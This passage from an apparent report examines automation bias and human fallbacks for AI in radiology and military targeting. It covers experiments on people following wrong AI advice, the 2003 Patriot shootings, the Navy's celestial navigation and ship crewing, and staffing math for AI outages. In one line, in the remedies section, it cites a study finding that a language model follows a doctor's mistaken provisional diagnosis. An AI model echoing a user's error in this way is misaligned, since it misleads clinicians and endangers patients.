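The best-known medical experiment dates from 2023. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images, as described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often each group chose the correct rating:

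| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone. A fall of 60 points therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice. The readings also affected no patients.

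Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

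Blinded graders scored the diagnostic reasoning of physicians with unaltered advice at 84.9% on average, and that of physicians whose advice contained planted errors at 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group had sound advice on half of its cases, so if the planted errors lowered scores only on the other half, the loss there was about 28 points.

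The trial had no group working without the model, so it does not show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Doctors are not much more gullible about machines than about human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

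Testing people is a more reliable way to learn whether they notice an AI's errors than asking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

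### Missing what the AI leaves unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested for errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they reread them with a commercial system that outlined suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked an area as suspicious.

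Without the AI, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, or ten of the 14. With the AI on, the typical reader found 39%, or between five and six. A second reader is most valuable for the cancers the AI misses, and about half of that value was lost when readers used the AI.

Readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases with the AI (39%) than alone (21%), even though the AI had wrongly marked something in every one. This may be because its scores were often low and a low score reassured readers, just as an unmarked image reassured them about real cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy breast examination on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when working alone. Only two did when the AI displayed scores of 35, 35 and 10.

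Both changes could also mean that the readers had become more reluctant to call women back. They all read without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a second time. Eye-tracking gave some evidence that readers' attention lapsed, but the changes were small. On the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it.

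Missed cancers made up nearly a quarter of the test, far more than in ordinary screening. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether readers are susceptible to automation bias, but it can't reliably estimate how many cancers they miss in practice. Automation bias is a reason to test readers rather than remove the AI, which can still do more good than harm overall. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans in the standard way.

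### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

The main defence experiments use a simple recognition task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right.

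Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after its advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures count every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how persuadable people were more than how often the AI misled them.

People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. If that holds for real work, maintaining people's ability to do the task without AI would also help them resist bad advice.

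In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%, but these figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for background, the researchers estimated the rates at about 8% and 18%.

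Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to refuse advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and the public had become more familiar with AI in between.

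Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds in which people already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. The experiment did not test for omission, so it does not show whether a cadet would spot a hostile aircraft that the AI had ignored.

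### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Wrong classifications contributed to two accidents during the invasion of Iraq. In one, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen, according to The Register's (2004) account of the official summary. Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system, had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

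The crew saw a dot on a screen and made a split-second decision, according to a 2004 press report preserved in the AI Incident Database. They had little other information. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, had failed unnoticed. FlightGlobal reported that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the newly trained operators lacked their usual links to headquarters.

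The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes, including firing doctrine, crew training and overly broad criteria for classifying something as a missile. It said crews were "trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had delayed firing.

The American reviews were more divided. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for drilling crews in set routines at the expense of critical thinking, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

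In the second accident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 on its way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's efforts after the accidents to make Patriot operators more vigilant, attributes both to a mix of human and machine failures.

The Tornado case is often used as an example of automation bias, and the crew did follow a wrong classification. But a more sceptical crew would still have needed independent evidence that the dot was a friendly jet. The transponder and the link to headquarters might have supplied it, and both were out of action. Training people to doubt a system does little good if they lack the means and time to check it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene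 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Crews can also be wrong to overrule a system. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A good test therefore has to include correct advice and count how often people reject it.

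### Which remedies work

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's, probably the most common suggestion, does not prevent automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. The same thing happened in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) after wrong feedback.

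These losses are much smaller than those in the 2023 mammography experiment, where radiologists saw the suggestion from the start. But the tasks, the people and the comparisons all differed, so answering first may not be why the losses were smaller. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice.

Answering first also leaves a record, so a hospital can see when a doctor abandoned a correct reading. With a chatbot, the doctor should keep that first judgement out of the prompt, because *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a doctor's mistaken provisional diagnosis can steer the model towards the same mistake.

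*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explaining an AI's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. In the 2023 mammography experiment, radiologists followed the simulated product's errors even though it could display a heatmap of the image. One difficulty, as Sánchez explains, is that software usually generates the explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of how the model reached it. A doctor may find the explanation persuasive without being better able to tell whether the answer is right. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the doctor can check, such as a spot on the scan or a line in the patient's notes.

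Showing uncertainty is more promising for errors of commission. The low scores in the breast-screening study may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, although the researchers did not test the system with the scores hidden. But a score can only appear beside something the AI has marked, so it doesn't help readers find a cancer the AI has missed, and it misleads them if the AI is confidently wrong. The system could mark more areas, but this would slow reading. AuntMinnie reported that readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

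General assurances about a system's quality are riskier. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the source of the advice as extensively tested, even though the advice was no more accurate. The cadets responded reasonably, but their behavior shows how much a supplier's claims could influence users.

Warnings are easy to give and may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an April 2026 experiment, 175 university students classified invented tissue samples, and the researchers concluded that warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. A warning might not still work on a busy doctor after months of good advice from an AI, and the physicians in Pakistan had received far more than a warning.

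### Planting errors in routine work

A hospital can also add known errors to ordinary work. It might add an old mammogram with a known cancer to a radiologist's list and remove the AI's mark, or add a healthy one with a false mark. Once the radiologist has recorded a decision, the software reveals the test and deletes the case so that nobody acts on it. Tests in colonoscopy would need recorded video, because nobody should alter the AI's boxes during a real examination. An intelligence unit could give its analysts old queries with a wrong answer from the model, but planted errors in targeting belong only in exercises.

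*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares live testing of this kind with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether staff have been told about automation bias, which European law expects them to bear in mind. The physicians in Pakistan would have passed that checklist. In a live test, the auditor would watch whether staff catch wrong outputs.

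Planting errors is better supported as a way to measure whether people catch mistakes than as a way to improve how well they do it. No trial in medicine or defence seems to have tested whether planted errors make people better at catching real ones. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to hope so. It found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so an occasional planted error might stop them from assuming that the system is always right.

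The main objection to these tests is that they take time and damage trust. Langer and colleagues warn that live tests need specialists to design and interpret them, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. Staff may also resent being tricked, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice.

Testing takes little time when the task is quick. At 34 seconds each, 40 planted mammograms would take one radiologist about 23 minutes. Most of the cost is in building the bank of cases and the software to insert them, and a hospital that tests its doctors without AI already needs much of the same bank. For an analyst who spends a day on each problem, 40 planted errors would take far too long, and a handful in an annual exercise is more realistic.

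An easier alternative is to count how often staff overrule the AI in normal work, but that rate is hard to interpret. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero could mean that staff approve everything or that the system is very accurate. With planted errors, the tester knows which advice was wrong.

The loss of trust is a more serious worry, and it depends on how managers run the test. They should tell staff that some errors are planted but not when they will appear, show people their own results promptly, and not punish anyone for a few misses. They should also track how often staff reject correct advice. If that rises after the programme starts, the planted errors are doing harm and managers should plant fewer.

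### Scoring the test

Suppose that a unit sees 40 planted errors and catches 28, a catch rate of 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson method, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.70, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 55% to 82%. If the unit had set itself a standard of 90%, it has clearly failed. If the standard was 80%, the test can't settle the matter.

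The interval also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If four people saw the same ten errors, or one person was responsible for most of the misses, the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows. If ten people saw four errors each, four results are too few to estimate reliably how often any one person notices errors.

The overall catch rate can hide a weakness with one type of error. If 20 of the errors were wrong marks and 20 were missing marks, and the unit caught 18 of the wrong marks but only 10 of the missing ones, its catch rates would be 90% and 50%. It should then practise searching unmarked images rather than work on general scepticism. With only 20 errors of each type, though, the confidence intervals are wide, at 70% to 97% for wrong marks and 30% to 70% for missing ones.

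If staff catch 28 of 40 AI errors, or 70%, the AI may not have caused the 12 misses. To find out, the unit has to give the same or equally difficult cases to comparable staff without AI. If they also get 28 right, the difficulty of the cases explains the misses. If they get 36 right, the AI's advice probably caused about eight of the 12 misses. The unit must also count how often its staff reject correct advice, because someone who rejected all advice would catch all 40 errors without being able to tell good advice from bad.

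Improvement is difficult to prove with a test this small. If the unit caught 34 of 40 planted errors after a training course, the rise from 70% to 85% could still be due to chance. The unit would need about 320 planted errors to measure a 70% catch rate to within five points either way, which is a good reason to pool results over several years or several hospitals.

The unit can still use the result for planning. If the AI makes 100 real errors a year, and the planted errors were about as hard to spot, people will miss roughly 30 of them, with a plausible range of 18 to 45.

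## Deciding which tasks need a human fallback and how many people it takes

A human fallback takes practice time every year and sometimes extra staff, so no hospital or army can maintain one for every task it hands to software. Whether a task should have one depends on how likely the system is to fail, how long the failure would last and how soon it would harm someone. It also depends on whether a second system, a delay or a transfer would work instead, and whether people working without the system would still do the task well enough to help.

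When an AI system fails, the delay can cause harm within minutes or only after years. A stroke patient loses brain tissue while waiting for someone to read the scan. Diabetic eye damage usually develops slowly, so a clinic that loses its screening software can photograph a patient's eyes and read the pictures the next week, or send them to a specialist elsewhere. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system caught 87.2% of cases without a specialist checking its results. A clinic that relies on such a system may have nobody who can do the task by hand, and that may be acceptable.

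Waiting doesn't help with a silent error, because nobody knows the error has occurred. Sánchez also reports on a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital would lose little if such a model went down, but it does need someone to check the model's results regularly.

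How long a system is unavailable matters as much as how likely it is to fail. The network fault that grounded American flights in November lasted a little over four hours, while one contractor thought that certifying a replacement for Claude could take 12 to 18 months. Planners should consider outages of hours, days and months separately, because many tasks that can stop for an afternoon can't stop for a year. Records give a fair idea of how often equipment breaks down, but they are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses when to strike and may hit many sites at once.

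A second system may be cheaper than a trained person, but it has to be independent of the one it backs up. Two AI tools on the same hospital network will both stop working if the network fails. Organisations can also lose their spare system unintentionally by moving everything onto one platform. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), said the US military's Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Transferring the work elsewhere has a similar weakness, since the hospital next door may use the same supplier.

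Unaided people are a useful fallback if they do better than whatever would happen without them, even if they do worse than the AI. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians scored 74% on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with access to it, while the model alone scored 92%. Losing the model would therefore have lowered the physicians' scores on those cases by only about two points. A hospital that let the model make the diagnoses by itself would drop from 92% to 74% in an outage. This is only one trial, but in general, the more of the work an AI does alone, the further performance falls when it stops.

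For a task that never had a manual version, the organisation has to either buy a second system or plan how to stop the task safely.

### One hospital task and one military task

Reading screening mammograms can usually wait. The women have no symptoms, and a few days' delay is unlikely to change the outcome for someone whose cancer has been growing for years. A hospital that loses its AI for a week could let the scans queue, send some to another hospital or switch to a rival product if it has one ready. Radiologists also did the whole job without AI until recently, so an adequate manual method exists. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, pairs of radiologists reading without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers that came to light at screening or before the next round, compared with 80.5% with AI support.

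Screening therefore needs people who can still read images without AI, mainly for outages that last longer than the reading can safely wait. It may not need enough of them to do all the reading at full speed from the first day. The answer would be different for an emergency department reading stroke scans, even with the same radiologists and software supplier.

Building a list of targets is harder to classify because the same software, Maven, serves tasks with very different deadlines. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Planners choosing a bridge to strike next week could wait a day for Maven to come back, but a headquarters that has just seen an enemy rocket launcher preparing to fire could not. Classifying each task separately therefore makes more sense than planning a single fallback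 for Maven.

For the rocket launcher, most of the alternatives look weak. An enemy has good reason to cut the connection at that moment, and the loss could last as long as the battle. Many of the older systems are gone. Another headquarters with a working connection might take over, but it would need to know the local situation and have a way to pass on the target. The remaining option is people with radios, maps and whatever imagery they can still get. They will be much slower but may still deal with the most urgent threats.

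Targeting also differs from medicine because a commander can often decline to act. A unit that loses its software can strike fewer targets, but cancers still need to be found when radiologists fall behind. A sound fallback standard would allow fewer strikes while keeping the same requirements for identifying a target and checking for civilians. Critics in Oliverio's article warned that the software's pace may already be too fast for people to check, so a unit should not try to match it by hand.

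### The dispute over letting skills go

Some skills become obsolete, and keeping them alive wastes time that people could spend on skills they need. The clearest medical example is open abdominal surgery, which the surgeon Nabil Chehade cites in Tanner's article. Keyhole and robotic techniques have made it less necessary.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because open surgery by someone who rarely does it could be more dangerous than the alternatives. A hospital might do better to keep two or three surgeons in regular practice and send patients to them, so that it keeps the skill even if most of its surgeons lose it.

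But Chehade's example involves a problem in the patient, such as unexpected bleeding, and not a robot that stops halfway through an operation. Better robots can make problems in the patient rarer and still leave the surgeon with no way to finish if the robot stops. A hospital deciding whether to give up open surgery should therefore count how often surgeons had to open the abdomen, both for medical reasons and because equipment failed. Chehade added that people have to work towards these solutions, which is a reason not to assume that they will arrive in time.

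The opposing argument is based on how likely the system is to fail. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* argued in 2015 that ships should keep manual methods because an attacker can disable electronic ones. In war, the enemy is trying to cause the failure, so years of reliable service offer limited reassurance. An attacker can also disable the primary system and its electronic backup together, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

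The two sides disagree mainly about when people would need the old skills. A surgeon's equipment usually fails in only one room, and the hospital has others. A jammed or hacked military network may fail everywhere at once, with nobody nearby to take over. Hospitals face the same problem when a cyberattack shuts down all their computers, so they can't always rely on Chehade's answer either.

It also matters how hard the skill would be to get back. An organisation that stops teaching a skill for two years can restart with the same instructors, but after twenty years it may have to look for people who remember it.

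### How the US Navy dropped celestial navigation and brought it back

The US Navy stopped maintaining its skill in celestial navigation when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it, and began to restore the skill about a decade later. In celestial navigation, a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun or stars above the horizon, then works out the ship's position from those angles, the time and a set of tables.

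The Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities, stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006, according to Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*. All training in the fleet also ended in 2006. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reported that training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011, and that by 2015 officials were rebuilding a programme for enlisted sailors. The Naval Academy resumed classroom teaching in the summer of 2015, after the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the subject reinstated. The Coast Guard Academy also dropped celestial navigation, from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

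The Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation because computers were so good. "The problem is, there's no backup," Ryan Rogers, the deputy head of the academy's seamanship and navigation department, told KSL. News reports mostly attributed the reversal to the threat of cyberattacks, which can't affect a sextant. Arneson, writing for the academy, said a ship could also lose electronic navigation through worn equipment, an electrical fault or a broken satellite, and that cyberattacks were not the most likely cause.

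There were some warning signs before the Navy's officer training corps stopped teaching navigation by the stars. Three years earlier, in 1997, a surprise exercise exposed serious cyber vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, according to Lawfare. It showed that an attacker might be able to disable systems the Navy depended on. The exercise tested communications rather than satellite navigation, so it did not prove that ships would lose track of their position.

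Celestial navigation passes most of the tests for a skill worth keeping. Its equipment works without a network, a ship in mid-ocean cannot hand the task to another ship, and a practised navigator can fix a position to within a mile or two in clear weather. That is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a missile, so the Navy was restoring a fallback for one use of satellite navigation and still needed other backups for the rest.

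The Navy put celestial navigation back on its list of required skills well before most new officers could do it. The academy's course included three hours on the subject, taught with slides, homework and tests. That may be enough time to explain the principle, but few people could learn to find a ship's position reliably in three hours. Nearly 600 midshipmen also got some exposure to it during summer training at sea. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen in early 2016 who had ever located themselves by the stars, one raised her hand halfheartedly and another wavered.

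### A proposal for what soldiers must still know

The US Army faces the same choice across a much wider range of work. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid 2026, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point) proposes that the Army draw a "competence line" through its tasks. Machines would do some tasks, people and machines would share others, and soldiers would still have to be able to do the rest without any machine assistance. Commanders would train and assess their soldiers according to where each task falls.

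Reid argues that the Army needs AI to sense, decide and strike faster than its enemies. She describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps uses Maven to process imagery, identify enemy preparations and pass approved targets to the units that will fire. But she wants soldiers to be able to fight when such systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient". She also wants commanders to ask whether their soldiers understand the tasks and assumptions that AI is taking over, not just whether they use it.

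The proposal is most useful for making the Army decide which tasks soldiers must still be able to do without AI. If it doesn't decide, soldiers will still lose some skills, and the Army will discover which ones by accident. An infantry battalion might let software format its orders, since a delay would be irritating rather than dangerous, but require every squad leader to be able to find a position on a paper map and call for artillery by radio. Sampson describes the Army returning to skills of this kind.

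Tasks shared between people and machines need the most care. In some of them, Reid wants human judgement to guard against flawed output, which requires people to notice errors as well as take over. A commander could easily classify a task as shared, see good results every day and never learn that the people had stopped contributing. AI agents make this more likely because, as Reid explains, they can carry out large parts of a staff process rather than help with a single step. A planner who used to check one summary may now receive a finished set of options, with many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

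Reid notes that the Army has not yet introduced these tools across all its combat formations, so many units could still measure how well their staff perform unaided before the software arrives.

### The Littoral Combat Ship and the cost of a small crew

Even skilled people will fail as a fallback if there are too few of them. The US Navy planned the staffing of its Littoral Combat Ship, a fast warship for shallow coastal waters, around automation and then had to add people. The automation was not AI, and the ship had many other problems, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recorded the crewing in unusual detail.

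The Navy planned for each Littoral Combat Ship to have a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 sailors to run whichever set of weapons and sensors it was carrying. A frigate needed about 170 people and a destroyer about 250, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). The small crew would mostly operate the ship, while contractors on shore did much of the maintenance.

By 2012, the Navy was warning in internal studies that a core crew of 40 was too small. When the first ship, USS Freedom, went to Singapore for ten months in 2013, the Navy added ten sailors to the core crew. The extra sailors helped enough that the Navy made the increase permanent, but the crews still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight. That was no more than crews of 40 had reported in earlier studies.

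Automation was supposed to remove much of the work, but not all of it operated as expected on the Freedom, a Navy commander said in MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*. Sailors told GAO that they slept much less when major equipment broke down, especially the diesel generators. When a machine breaks down, a small crew has to do without its help and also repair it.

To cope, sailors assigned to the weapons and sensors stood watches and maintained the engines, and contractors who were on board to help with repairs in effect served as extra engineers. Members of the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them. This worked partly because the Freedom was carrying equipment for fighting small boats, and the crew for that equipment included engineers. The crew for the submarine-hunting equipment had no engineers, and the ship's own engineers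 did not know how they would manage on such a mission.

Hospitals could easily make the same mistake by counting one person in two plans. If radiology plans to borrow emergency doctors during an outage, and the emergency department plans to borrow radiologists, each plan could work when only one department loses its computers, but not when the whole hospital does and both departments need their own staff.

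After a 2016 review, the Navy merged the two groups into a single crew of about 70, trained for one type of mission, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022). GAO told Congress in 2016 that the original plan had been for 55 to 60 in total. The core crew had grown by a quarter, but the ship's specifications allowed no more than 50 core sailors, and adding berths would have required significant design changes. An organisation that cuts staff can usually rehire eventually, but it may have nowhere to put them if it has designed the building, ship or control room around the smaller number.

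The small crew also saved less money than it seemed to. GAO's 2022 report sets out the Navy's successive estimates of what each ship would cost per year, excluding the weapons and sensor packages:

| Annual cost per ship, in 2010 dollars | 2010 estimate | 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crew and other unit personnel | $7.4 million | $10.9 million |
| Maintenance | $6.1 million | $18.5 million |
| All operating and support costs | $36.6 million | $59.4 million |

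Maintenance costs rose by $12.4 million per ship, more than the entire 2019 cost of personnel. Crew size can't explain all of the increase, since the ships also had engine problems and the early estimates were unrealistic. But GAO linked the small crew directly to the use of contractors for work that sailors would otherwise have done. When the Navy cut crews on other ships earlier, higher maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel, according to GAO, and maintenance backlogs kept growing. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, but GAO did not separate their effects.

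### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The staff reductions credited to AI targeting are far larger. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did so with only 20 soldiers, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence.

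The comparison is rough. The corps achieved its result in exercises, where nobody was trying to kill the staff or destroy the network, while the Iraq cell worked in a real war. Computers and communications also got much better between the two, so some of the saving probably had nothing to do with AI. And although the exercise cell had only 20 people, the Army may have given the other 1,980 different work rather than dismissing them.

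If soldiers working by hand were only as productive as their predecessors in 2003, a cell of 20 that lost Maven could do about 1% of its usual work. Better ordinary software might raise that to several per cent. To restore full output by hand, the Army would need to find almost 2,000 people with the right skills, probably during a battle.

More recent combat suggests a smaller but still very large gap. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and intelligence, so it does not measure what people could do without Maven. But it suggests that commanders now plan operations at a pace that no manual staff of similar size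 could sustain.

Keeping 2,000 people in reserve would cancel the benefit of the software, and no army is likely to do it. The realistic choice is to set a lower output for the fallback and staff it properly. At 2003 productivity, a corps that wanted to process a tenth of its normal targets by hand would need about 200 trained people. They could spend most of their time on other jobs, as long as those jobs did not also get busier when the network failed. The corps would also have to decide in advance which tenth of the targets mattered most.

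### An illustration from breast screening

MASAI lets us work through a similar problem for a hospital. Besides finding more cancers, AI support cut the reading workload by 44.2%, Sánchez reports, because software sorted the scans by risk and most then needed only one reader. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. A hospital would therefore have good reason to adopt such a system and might well employ fewer readers as a result.

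The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose that reading every scan twice without AI takes radiologists 100 hours a day, and that the 44% cut in workload saves 44% of those hours. With AI, the hospital needs 56 hours. It adds a 10% margin for sickness and busy days, so it staffs for about 62.

Then the AI goes down for ten working days. If the radiologists return to reading every scan twice, they fall behind by 38.4 hours of work a day and have 384 hours of unread scans after ten days. Once the AI is back, reading those scans takes only about 215 hours. But new scans still take up 56 hours a day, which leaves the radiologists just 5.6 hours a day for the backlog, so they need about 38 working days to clear it.

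In general, the number of days needed to clear the backlog is

T = D × (1 − c) ÷ m

where D is the length of the outage in days, c is the staff's capacity as a share of the manual workload (here 0.616) and m is the margin above the workload with AI (here 0.10). The margin has a powerful effect because it appears twice: a larger one makes the backlog smaller and also clears it faster.

| Margin above the workload with AI | Reader-hours a day | Unread work after ten days | Working days to clear it | Longest extra wait for a result |
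|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 440 hours | Never | 4.4 days |
| 10% | 62 | 384 hours | 38 | 3.8 days |
| 20% | 67 | 328 hours | 16 | 3.3 days |
| 30% | 73 | 272 hours | 9 | 2.7 days |
| 50% | 84 | 160 hours | 3 | 1.6 days |

The outage looks much less alarming in the last column. With a 10% margin, the queue lasts for weeks, but no woman waits more than about four extra working days if the radiologists read the scans in the order they arrived. By the end of the outage they have finished roughly the first six days' scans, so the woman at the front of the queue has waited just under four days. After that the queue moves faster. That delay is probably tolerable for screening.

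Preventing the backlog altogether would be very expensive, because the hospital would need another 38.4 reader-hours every working day, or about 9,600 hours a year, to avoid a single backlog of 384. Clearing it with overtime afterward would be far cheaper. If 20 radiologists shared the 215 hours of work left when the AI returned, each would work about 11 extra hours.

Reading each scan once instead of twice would take 50 hours a day, so the reduced staff could do it with no backlog. They could use the remaining 11.6 hours to read nearly a quarter of the scans a second time, perhaps those of women at higher risk. But single reading could miss more cancers. If the hospital screens 1,000 women a day, two radiologists reading each scan without AI would find about 50 cancers over the ten days, at the rate in the trial. If a single reader missed a tenth of those, five women with cancer would get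 a false all-clear, which is much worse than waiting four days for a correct answer.

Once the system is working again, the hospital could also find some of the cancers missed during the outage by running the AI on those scans and having staff look again at any it marks as high risk. At the trial's rates, AI-supported reading would find about 64 cancers among those 10,000 women, although some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm.

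A long outage changes the decision. If the supplier withdrew the software and the hospital went a year without a replacement, the longest wait would reach about 96 working days. The hospital would have to hire radiologists, send scans elsewhere or accept single reading. Hiring could be slow. Tanner quotes Theo Zanos, the head of health AI at Northwell Health, as saying that radiologists are scarcer than ever. Other hospitals might be unable to take the scans, particularly if they had bought the same product and cut their own staff.

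These figures also assume that radiologists who have worked with AI for years can still read scans without it as fast as they used to. If each scan took them 20% longer, the ten-day outage would leave a backlog of 487 hours of reading instead of 384, and clearing it would take 49 working days instead of 38.

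## Teaching the skill and keeping it fresh

A hospital with enough radiologists to cover an AI outage can still fail its patients if the younger ones never learned to read scans without AI. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI stops trainees from learning. They know much more about how trained people forget skills, but mostly from studies of soldiers and pilots.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

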